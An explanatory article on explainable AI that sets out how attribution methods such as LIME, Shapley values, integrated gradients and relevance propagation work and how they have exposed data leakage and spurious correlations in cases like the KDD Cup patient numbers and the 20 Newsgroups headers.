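# Explaining AI models to debug them, to earn users' trust and to answer to regulators

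## How an attribution method explains a model's decision

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how to explain, in terms people can follow, why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. People usually want such an explanation for one of three reasons. Developers hope to find faults in a model, the people who work with it hope to learn when to rely on it, and organisations have to answer for its decisions to regulators and to the people they affect. Whether the same explanation can serve all three purposes depends first on what the methods compute.

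A machine-learning model takes an input, such as a patient's record, and returns a prediction, such as a risk of 0.80. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the model's rules by adjusting its internal numbers, which can run to millions, until its predictions fit a collection of examples with known answers. Developers usually judge a model by its held-out accuracy, meaning its accuracy on examples from the same source as the training data but kept out of training. This figure can overstate how well the model will perform in use, because both sets of examples can share a quirk that will be missing there. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) mentions a medical data set in which the patient's identification number happened to correlate heavily with the answer.

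People want explanations for different reasons. Developers want to know whether a system works as intended and complies with equality law, while people affected by a decision want to know whether they were treated fairly and how to get a better result next time (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, *Explaining Explanations in AI*, 2019). Regulators check developers' compliance from outside. Users have to decide whether to act on a model's output, as a doctor does with a suggested diagnosis. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a single prediction from trusting a model enough to deploy it.

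### Models that people can read, and models that need explaining

An interpretable model needs no separate explanation because it is simple enough for a person to read its workings directly. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. Its only rules are to predict arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences, and to predict no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida. On those data, the model's error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial risk score used by American courts that takes in more than 130 factors.

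A deep neural network has no built-in explanation that people can read, so a separate procedure has to compute one after training. Rudin opposes relying on these post hoc explanations where the stakes are high. An explanation that reproduced everything the model computes would be the model, Rudin argues, and would make the original unnecessary. Every post hoc explanation of a complicated model must therefore be wrong somewhere, and its reader generally does not know where. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) agrees that explanations lose information, but it does not accept without evidence that a model is "inherently interpretable" either. Researchers had considered attention mechanisms, a component of language models, inherently interpretable until several studies cast doubt on whether attention weights reflect the model's reasoning.

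Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Rudin shows how much the two can differ with the example of criminal risk scores, most of which use age and criminal history but not race. Because race correlates with both in the available data, the rule "this person will be arrested because they are black" could reproduce such a model's outputs quite accurately and still misdescribe its computation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's actual reasoning, and suggest that this may be the worst case. The judge cannot detect the problem by inspecting the explanation, because someone who understood the model well enough to check it would not have needed it. Jacovi and Goldberg add that strict faithfulness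 is probably unattainable, so it is more useful to measure how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

Explanations can also be local, covering one decision, or global, covering the model as a whole. A feature that dominates one decision may hardly matter across the rest. Most of the best-known tools are local. They produce a feature attribution, which is a set of scores for how much each input feature contributed to one output. For an image, the features are pixels, and developers usually display the scores as a heat map over the picture. Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace the main families of these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions. Each method has to define, for example, what it means for a feature to be absent.

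### LIME

The obvious way to learn what a feature contributes is to remove it and see how the output changes. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, does this many times. It requires only the ability to run the model, not access to its internals.

LIME first cuts the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar neighbouring pixels in a photograph, although the model itself may use quite different features. It then makes thousands of copies of the input, each with a random selection of words deleted or patches painted grey. It runs the model on every copy, records the output, and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. Finally, it fits a linear model to the weighted results. The linear model adds up one fixed number for every piece still present, and LIME allows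 only a few of these numbers, say ten, to differ from zero. Those few numbers are the explanation. For a model that predicts flu, "sneeze" and "headache" might receive positive scores and "no fatigue" a negative one.

In symbols, let $f$ be the model, $x$ the input and $g$ a candidate linear model. Each altered copy $z$ has a companion $z'$, a string of ones and zeros that records which pieces are on. LIME looks for

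$$\xi(x)=\underset{g}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

The sum measures how badly $g$ approximates the model near $x$. The weight $\pi_x$ shrinks as the distance $D$ between copy and original grows, at a rate that the width $\sigma$ controls. The penalty $\Omega$ is zero while $g$ uses at most $K$ pieces and infinite beyond that, which keeps the explanation short. Solving this exactly is impractical, so LIME first selects $K$ pieces with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak weights to zero, and then sets their weights by ordinary least squares.

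Ribeiro and colleagues checked LIME's faithfulness on models whose workings they could read, namely logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any input. LIME recovered over 90 per cent of the features these models used. That is a good result for small models, but for a deep network there is no correct list of features to compare against. The paper also describes two ways LIME can fail. The pieces into which it divides the input may be unsuitable for explaining the decision. For example, no selection of patches can explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. Or the model may be so far from linear, even close to the input, that no linear formula is faithful to it. LIME can measure how well its formula fits the altered copies, and its designers suggest showing users the result.

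A single local explanation gives a poor picture of the whole model. To give a better one, the same paper adds a step that picks a small set of inputs whose explanations together cover the most influential features, so that a person with time for ten explanations does not read ten similar ones.

### Shapley values

LIME's distance measure and width $\sigma$ are chosen by judgement, whereas Shapley values come from a theorem. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley showed how to divide a sum of money fairly among players who earned it together, when some of them contribute more in certain combinations. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) built on earlier work to apply his solution to predictions, under the name SHAP. The players are the model's features, and the sum to divide is the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction.

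Suppose a hospital model estimates a patient's risk from two features, the patient's age and the record number that the hospital's computer assigned. The average risk is 0.10. Someone who knew only this patient's age would expect the model to output 0.20. Someone who knew only the record number would expect 0.60, and with both features the output is 0.80. The explanation must therefore divide 0.70 between age and record number. How much each one adds depends on which comes first, and the Shapley value is the average over the possible orders:

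| Order | Age adds | Record number adds |
|---|---|---|
| Age, then record number | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Record number, then age | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The two scores sum to 0.70, as they must. For any number of features the formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a group of features already known, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only that group is known. The bracket is how much the expected prediction changes when feature $i$ also becomes known. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly that group comes before $i$. With two features, both fractions equal one half, so age receives ½(0.20 − 0.10) + ½(0.80 − 0.60) = 0.15.

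A single number per feature hides the features' joint effects. In this example, age alone adds 0.10 and the record number alone adds 0.50, which sums to 0.60. The remaining 0.10 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, extend the method to report such joint effects separately.

The attraction of Shapley values is a uniqueness result. Lundberg and Lee ask three things of an attribution that adds up scores. The scores plus the average must equal the model's output (local accuracy). A feature that is missing from the input must get zero (missingness). And if someone alters the model so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall (consistency). Only the Shapley values satisfy all three. LIME with its usual settings does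 not, but Lundberg and Lee showed that a change of settings turns it into a way of computing them. One drops the penalty $\Omega$ and replaces the closeness weight by

$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)},$$

where $M$ is the number of pieces and $|z'|$ the number switched on. The weight is infinite when all pieces are on or all are off. In the hospital example this forces the fitted formula to give exactly 0.80 and 0.10 in those two cases, and the best fit to the other two is then 0.15 for age and 0.55 for the record number, as before.

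The first difficulty is the amount of computation required. As *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out, computing exact scores requires averaging over all $2^p$ groups of $p$ features, which is more than a billion groups for 30 features. General-purpose software therefore samples the groups, so its scores are somewhat noisy. For models made of decision trees, which are common for tabular data in finance and medicine, Lundberg and colleagues found an algorithm that computes the exact scores in a manageable number of steps.

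The other, deeper difficulty is that the theorem gives a unique answer only after somebody has chosen $v$, and "knowing only the age" can be read in two ways. The conditional version averages the model's output over patients of the same age, with whatever record numbers such patients tend to have. The interventional version fixes the age and fills in record numbers from patients of all ages. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions are sure to agree only if the features are statistically independent, but features in real data seldom are.

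### Gradients, integrated gradients and relevance propagation

Switching pieces off is slow for an image with many thousands of pixels. For a neural network, it is faster to compute the gradient, the rate at which an output changes as each input changes, using the same calculation that trains the network. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took the gradient of the score for a class, such as "dog", with respect to every pixel and drew its size as a heat map. This takes only one backward pass through the network. A high value on the map marks a pixel where a small change would move the class score most. The map therefore measures the score's sensitivity to each pixel, which is different from how much each pixel contributed to the score.

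The difference matters where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with one input whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the only feature there is gets no credit for an output that it produced entirely by itself. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the actual input:

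$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the feature the full credit of 1. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. Each score is a share of that difference, and the shares can change with the baseline. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral.

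Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its class with certain desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they supply four corrected versions. Even a sound uniqueness theorem does not settle which method to use, because Shapley values have one too and the two methods can disagree. For example, suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that it is "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

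Layer-wise relevance propagation, from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, takes a different route to a heat map. It begins with the output score and passes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Each neuron $k$ divides its relevance $R_k$ among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they supplied:

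$$R_{i\leftarrow k}=R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}},$$

where $a_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the strength of its connection to $k$. If a neuron with relevance 6 received 4 from one source and −1 from another, a total of 3, the sources get 8 and −2, which still sum to 6. This conservation holds from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output. A positive score counts as evidence for the class and a negative score as evidence against it.

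Conservation alone does not make the scores meaningful. Bach and colleagues construct a rule that conserves relevance but gives every input a score with the same sign as the output, so nothing in a picture could count against the classification. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks with the same output for every possible input can receive different relevance scores. This is a serious defect for somebody interested only in how outputs depend on inputs, but somebody who wants to know how a particular network arrives at its outputs may expect differently built networks to have different explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg list the idea that equal predictions imply equal reasoning among the assumptions behind tests of faithfulness, without defending it.

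Attribution methods define credit in many different ways, so their scores often conflict. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of importance and 0 means no relation.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the decision, without using scores. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 but would have granted it if the income had been £45,000. The applicant can use this explanation without understanding anything about the model.

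To find such a statement, a computer searches for the altered input $x'$ closest to the real input that gets the desired output $y'$. It minimises $\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x')$, raising $\lambda$ until the output is near enough to the target. The distance $d$ defines what counts as a small change. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the size of each feature's change by that feature's typical spread and adding up the results, which favours changing a few features over changing many slightly.

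The search needs supervision. When Wachter and colleagues tried it with a simpler distance measure on a network that predicts law students' first-year grades, it produced values such as 0.3 and −0.4 for race, a variable that can only be 0 or 1. Once they restricted race to valid values, every counterfactual for a Black student changed the student's race to white, which exposed a bias in the network. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race played no part, because it describes only one of many changes that would have altered the outcome.

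### The model, the world and the right answer

The record number's score of 0.55 in the hospital example describes the model. It does not mean that record numbers make people ill, or that a new number would make this patient safer. Sarpong and Commey stress that most attributions measure association and describe causes only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and the data rarely meet.

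Even how closely the attributions follow the model depends on the choice of $v$. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body-mass index. The interventional Shapley values gave body-mass index no credit, while the conditional values gave it some because it correlates with features the model does use. Chen and colleagues do not regard either answer as a mistake. For a model of loan defaults, they reset applicants' features to the average in order of importance. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking, so interventional values suit an applicant who wants to know what would change the model's prediction. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000. The conditional ranking recovered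 more of the 40, because it spreads credit to correlated genes that the model did not use. A biologist might prefer it for choosing which genes to test next, though the test is still needed to establish a cause.

Heat maps also show only where the influential pixels are, not what the network does with them. Rudin reproduces two heat maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost identical. Anyone shown only the husky map would be just as reassured if the network were always wrong.

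The formulas for these scores use a model, an input and sometimes a baseline or a set of comparison data, but not the correct answer. The hospital model's scores would be 0.15 and 0.55 whether the patient later fell ill or stayed well. A faithful method has to work this way, since it must explain wrong predictions as accurately as right ones. A doctor who sees 0.55 beside "record number" may well conclude that something is wrong, but only because the doctor already knows that a record number should be unrelated to health.

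## Data leakage and how attributions have exposed it

A record number that predicts illness is a typical sign of data leakage. In *Leakage in data mining*, Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues (2012) define leakage as the introduction of information about the prediction target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". The leaked information is present in both the training and test data, but it is missing or worthless once the model is in use.

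The word "legitimately" is hard to apply because the same column can be fair evidence in one task and a leak in another. Two of the paper's four authors had already proposed a rule for models that predict future events, in *Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009). The rule starts from the moment $t$ when someone has to make a decision, such as whether to give an incoming patient preventive treatment against pneumonia. The outcome becomes known only later, at $t+\Delta t$. A training example is free of leakage if every value in its input was observed by time $t$ and not updated afterwards. This is hard to guarantee with hospital databases, because staff keep adding to old records.

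The rule suggests checking whether each feature's value would exist, and mean the same thing, when the model is used. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. A new patient who has not been diagnosed would not yet be taking them. Rosset and colleagues met a similar problem when they modelled which companies would buy IBM software. Their customer histories stopped at a fixed date, but they had only the current versions of the companies' websites. A model would have learned that the word "Websphere", the name of an IBM product, predicts a purchase of that product, when the purchase had probably happened before the word appeared on the site.

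A patient's record number can be a source of leakage even though it exists from the day of admission. Its link with disease may be an accident of how someone assembled the data, and in that case the link won't hold at another hospital.

A feature can be a legitimate predictor without causing the outcome. Lundberg and colleagues found that the time of day helped a model predict how long operations last, especially just after 7:30 and 8:30 in the morning. The hospitals schedule long elective operations at those times, so the hour is valid evidence for as long as they keep doing so, even though it doesn't make operations take longer.

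### Why leakage raises the test score

Leakage raises a model's held-out accuracy because the process that put the answer into the training data usually put it into the test data too. Developers can therefore miss it, since they notice most faults when held-out accuracy drops.

The 2008 INFORMS Data Mining Contest is an example of leakage. Contestants had to identify hospital records with a diagnosis of pneumonia, so the organisers first deleted the pneumonia codes from the data. If a patient had no other diagnosis, the record was still marked as medical but listed no condition, and every such record in the test data was certain to be a positive case. Rosset and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that used the number of condition codes as an ordinary quantity, and its AUC on held-out data was 0.80. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one,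 so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) They then treated the number of codes as a category, which let the model give "no codes" its own weight, and the AUC rose to 0.88.

The extra 0.08 would have disappeared in real use, because hospitals don't delete a diagnosis before asking for a prediction of it. Rosset and colleagues exploited the leak knowingly and won the contest. But they also reached 0.88 without giving the model their hand-made leakage feature, apparently because their feature-construction software had rebuilt it from other columns. A team that had never noticed the deleted codes could have produced the same score and mistaken it for real predictive performance.

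To catch leaks, they recommend exploring the data before modelling, with few preconceptions about its contents; distrusting results that look too good, such as a jump of 0.08 from a trivial change to the model; and trying the model early under conditions close to real use. They don't list feature attribution, although it might have helped here. It could have shown that an absence of recorded illness made pneumonia more likely, and a doctor would surely have wondered why.

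### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 reviews, from 17 fields, in which researchers had checked machine-learning studies in their own fields for errors. Together the reviews identified 294 affected papers, and leakage appeared in every review. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had 648 affected papers in 30 fields when they last updated it in May 2024.

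These counts are a lower bound. Different fields use different words for the same mistake, which makes a systematic search difficult, and most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. The counts also don't give a general rate, because the share of affected papers varies widely between reviews. One review of legal prediction found pitfalls in 156 of 171 papers, and one in neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122.

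Correcting leakage can overturn a study's main finding. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined research on predicting civil wars. Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models far outperform logistic regression, a much older method. Every paper that made this claim had a leak, and the advantage disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leaks. Publication in a prestigious journal doesn't rule out leakage. According to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a cancer study that *Nature* published in 2020 had gathered over 600 citations before anyone discovered leakage in it.

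How much an attribution could help depends on the kind of leak. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types in three groups. In the first, researchers fail to keep training and test data apart, for instance by leaving copies of the same example in both. In the second, the model uses an illegitimate feature, meaning one it should not have access to. In the third, the test data do not represent the cases the study makes claims about, as when a model meant for new patients is tested on more samples from patients in the training data. Only an illegitimate feature is an obvious column that an attribution method could highlight. A model that has memorised duplicate patients may still base its predictions on age and blood pressure, so its attributions could look sensible. Of the 41 papers on the running list, only seven report illegitimate features.

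### The patient numbers

The best-known example of a leaking feature comes from another contest of 2008, the KDD Cup, for which Siemens supplied data on breast cancer. Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), in *Breast Cancer Identification*, describe how they won it. The training data covered 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. Siemens's software had marked 102,294 suspicious spots on their mammograms and described each with 117 numerical features, whose meaning the organisers did not explain. Each patient also had an identification number, and the numbers fell into groups with very different rates of cancer:

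| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% (18 patients) |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

Perlich and colleagues suspected that the organisers had merged data from different institutions, perhaps a screening centre with few cancers and a treatment centre with many. The organisers later explained that they had combined data from different time periods to get more positive cases. The pattern also held in the test data, so models that used it scored better in the competition.

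How much the number helped depended on the task. The first task was to rank the suspicious spots, with a maximum score of 0.1. On the team's internal test, adding the number group raised a simple linear model's score from 0.0834 to 0.0882. The second task was to list as many healthy patients as possible without including any patient with cancer. Models without the number typically included a patient with cancer within about 200 patients, while models with it listed around 1,100 before doing so. The team submitted a list of 1,020 and won by a wide margin.

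Perlich and colleagues found the pattern through exploratory analysis, without an attribution method, and their report illustrates it with a plot of the suspicious spots against patient number. Eight years later, Ribeiro and colleagues used the case to argue for LIME. They reasoned that the problem would be extremely hard to spot from the predictions and the raw data, but much easier to spot with explanations, which would list the patient number among the reasons. They ran no experiment on the case and instead demonstrated LIME on other data, including newsgroup posts with telltale headers. The original report also weakens their claim that the problem would be so hard to spot without explanations, since Perlich and colleagues found it by looking at the raw data.

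The second half is plausible as long as the patient number is one of the model's inputs. Rosset and colleagues remark that it is not a variable one would naturally use to detect cancer, and their team added it only after seeing what it revealed. If a developer had left it out, no attribution could have listed it.

Leaving out the patient numbers would not have stopped the leak. Perlich and colleagues tested whether the 117 image features also revealed the source of the data, perhaps through small differences in how machines were calibrated. They trained a model to recognise which number group a spot came from, using only harmless spots so that cancer itself could not reveal the group. The model picked out the lowest group with an AUC of 0.865 and the highest with 0.75. Any reasonable model could therefore infer the group to some extent, and with it the group's rate of cancer. They concluded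 that all the results in the contest were probably inflated, including those of teams that never looked at the numbers. An attribution for one of those teams' models would have spread the credit over unexplained image features, and a reader would have seen nothing recognisably wrong.

### A leak that shows in heat maps

Another case is closer to what Ribeiro and colleagues had in mind, though the leak lies in how researchers split the data. *Rethinking HyperSpectral Image Classification (HSIC) Benchmark with Explainability (xAI)* (Dabo, Linardi and Paris, 2026) studies models that map crops and land cover from hyperspectral images, which record a hundred or more wavelengths of light for every pixel. Each model receives a small square patch, such as 7 by 7 pixels, and labels the pixel in the centre.

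Researchers often have only one labelled image, and they commonly assign its pixels to training and testing at random. Two neighbouring pixels can then end up on opposite sides of the split, although their 7-by-7 patches share 42 of 49 pixels. Dabo and colleagues compared this with a stricter split. They trained on the right side of each image, tested on the left, and masked a strip along the boundary so that no pixel appeared in both sets. The accuracy of the five neural networks they tested fell on every image:

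| Image | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, separated split |
|---|---|---|
| Indian Pines | 95–100% | 39–65% |
| Salinas | 99–100% | 82–86% |
| Pavia University | 99–100% | 63–70% |

For three of the networks, Dabo and colleagues then computed integrated gradients for the test patches and averaged them into one heat map per model and image. With the separated split, importance was concentrated around the centre of the patch, where the pixel to be labelled is, while it was more spread out with the random split.

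Because a heat map alone does not establish what a model depends on, they also intervened on the input. They set a central region of the patch to zero and measured how far the model's probability for the correct class fell on average:

$$\mathrm{AMIE}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[p(y\mid X)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[p(y\mid X\text{ with the central region set to }0)\bigr].$$

Blanking the centre lowered the probability for every model under the separated split. Under the random split, blanking the central pixel made almost no difference, which suggests that the models could identify the crop without using the pixel they were labelling. Blanking larger regions removed so much of the patch that the results were hard to interpret.

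Earlier studies had already described this leak and reported drops of up to 10 per cent in accuracy before Dabo and colleagues used heat maps to see what it does to a model's behaviour. A diffuse heat map would probably not have alarmed anyone who had no leak-free model to compare it with, because a pixel's surroundings are legitimate evidence too. For example, a pixel in the middle of a maize field is probably maize.

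Some of the drop in accuracy under the separated split probably reflects a harder task rather than the removal of the leak. The left side of an image may differ from the right, and Dabo and colleagues compare the task to generalising to a new area. A shortage of training data cannot explain the drop, since the models trained on 60 or 70 per cent of the data under the separated split and only 30 per cent under the random one.

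### Faults that begin after the tests

Leakage makes a model look better in testing than it will be in use. A pipeline fault can affect even a model that developers have tested properly. The software that supplies its inputs starts to deliver wrong values, and performance drops without any error message. Lundberg and colleagues showed how attributions can find such faults, using the model of operating times mentioned above. Their data covered 147,000 procedures over four years at two large hospitals, with 2,185 features for each procedure. They trained the model on the first year, then ran it on the other three years as if it were in service.

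Their method applies Shapley values to the model's error instead of its prediction, so unlike ordinary attributions, it needs the correct answer. Suppose an operation lasts 120 minutes, and learning which room it takes place in moves the forecast from 100 minutes to 110. The error shrinks from 20 minutes to 10, so in this simple case the room gets a score of −10. If the room were wrong and moved the forecast to 90, the error would grow to 30 and the score would be +10. Plotting these scores over time shows whether each feature is making the forecasts better or worse.

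To test this, Lundberg and colleagues deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 in the last third of the records. The model's overall error did not reveal the swap, because the two rooms handled only a small fraction of all procedures. However, the plot for room 6 moved clearly from negative to positive where the swap began. Monitoring the inputs alone could miss such a fault, because swapping the names of two equally busy rooms leaves the input statistics looking the same.

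The plots also exposed a fault that the researchers had not introduced deliberately. Shortly after the simulated deployment began, the error due to the general anaesthesia feature spiked. The researchers traced the spike to procedures at one hospital where the field for the type of anaesthesia was blank. A configuration problem in the hospital's record system had broken the link that normally filled in this field when staff completed a related note. The researchers had not noticed the problem when they cleaned the data.

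A third plot looked like another fault but reflected a real change at the hospital, whose records were correct. A feature marking a heart procedure, ablation for atrial fibrillation, slowly went from improving the model's forecasts to making them worse. New catheters and specialised staff had made the procedure faster, so the forecasts were out of date. An attribution could show which feature had gone wrong and when, but the researchers had to go back to the hospital to find out why.

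The same plots would be less useful for detecting leakage before deployment. A leaking feature lowers the error on test data, so its plot would look excellent until the model was used on real cases. Even after deployment, the plots can reveal leakage only once the true outcomes are known. A hospital knows how long an operation took on the same day, but it would have to wait much longer to measure the errors of a model that predicts death within five years.

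### Leakage inside an explanation

"Label leakage" also has a separate meaning that concerns explanations rather than data. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, point out that methods such as LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients score features for or against one chosen class. A reader who sees only the highest-scoring features sees the evidence for that class without the evidence against it. In their example, a patient whose discharge note includes "denies chest pain" has a true chance of returning to hospital of 55 per cent. If the explanation leaves out "denies", the chance may appear to be 80 per cent.

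Jethani and colleagues prove that when an explanation is computed for the true class, the features it selects can predict that class better than the full input does. Using the model's predicted class instead removes this effect on average, but an explanation can still make an individual prediction look more certain than it is. This can happen even when the training data contain no leak.

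## Spurious correlations and how explanations have exposed them

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the data but has no meaningful connection to the task. A model that relies on one can score well on held-out data but fail where the link is absent. Researchers often call such a feature a shortcut.

Spurious correlations overlap with leakage. A leak stops being useful once the model is deployed, and a spurious feature has nothing to do with what the model is supposed to recognise. The patient numbers in the breast cancer contest were both. The blood-pressure drugs that helped a model predict high blood pressure were a leak but not spurious, because they are obviously connected with the disease. A feature can also be spurious without being a leak. Some kinds of fish tend to appear in photographs with the person who caught them, so a model can learn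 to identify them from the person's presence. This feature remains useful if the model goes on receiving anglers' photographs.

Spurious correlations can arise from confounding, in which a third factor, called a confounder, influences both the feature and the outcome. If one hospital treats the most seriously ill patients and also prints its own style of label on X-rays, the label will correlate with serious illness although neither causes the other. Not every confounded feature is spurious, however. Yellow fingers are a reasonable warning sign of lung cancer because smoking causes both.

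Which correlations count as spurious is partly a matter of judgement. In *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) object to the view that a clinical model cheats when it picks up traces of hospital routine, such as which machine took an X-ray. Radiologists also want to know who ordered an image and why, and an algorithm cannot separate disease from routine. The problem is that routines differ between hospitals and change over time.

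Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was reacting to involuntary movements of the questioner. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) uses the name for models that reach correct answers through a spurious correlation.

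### Newsgroup posts

Researchers have long tested text classifiers on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from online discussion groups. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity by the words they contained. It classified 94.0 per cent of held-out posts correctly. But when they explained one of its predictions with LIME, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion.

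A count confirmed the link in the training data. "Posting" appears in 22 per cent of the examples, and 99 per cent of those are in the atheism class. Deleting the headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often.

To find out how much this mattered, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about each subject. They also trained a second classifier on the posts after removing many of the suspicious features by hand.

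| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The original classifier scored little better on the web pages than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but a developer who went by held-out accuracy would have chosen it. The cleaned classifier also did much worse on web pages than on posts. Some shortcuts may have survived the cleaning, but they probably do not account for the whole gap, because web pages are also a different kind of text.

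Ribeiro and colleagues then recruited lay people with a basic knowledge of religion through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to choose between the two classifiers. Each participant saw explanations of both classifiers side by side, limited to six posts and six words per post, and picked the one they expected to work better in the real world. The test had four versions with 100 participants each. The explanations came either from LIME or from a simpler procedure that deletes the most influential words until the prediction changes, and the posts were chosen either at random or to cover the most influential features.

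Participants were good at finding the better classifier in all four versions, and best with LIME and the selected posts. However, no group saw the posts without explanations, so the test does not measure how much the explanations added. Ribeiro and colleagues cite indirect evidence from an earlier study, in which participants looked at many classification mistakes in the same collection without noticing its problems. The choice was also easier than the one most developers face, because participants had a better classifier for comparison and "Posting" is obviously not a religious word.

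### Horse photographs

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies. Lapuschkin and colleagues found a similar but unintended flaw in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They compared a deep neural network with a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small patches across an image. Both had excellent test accuracy on classes such as "horse" and "car".

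Heat maps from layer-wise relevance propagation showed that the two classifiers worked very differently. For one photograph of a horse, the neural network's map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map was concentrated on a small tag in the lower left corner that gave the picture's source. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked through the collection and found that about a fifth of the horse images carried such a tag and that it was distinctive of that class.

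They edited images to confirm that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the classifier's decision and left the neural network's almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari that the classifier had labelled correctly, its answer changed from "car" to "horse".

Most horse images had no tag, so the Fisher vector classifier must have used other features too. In some pictures it responded to wooden hurdles and other signs of horse riding. Hurdles could help it recognise horses in show-jumping photographs from any source, though not a horse in a field. The tag can help only in collections where horse images carry it.

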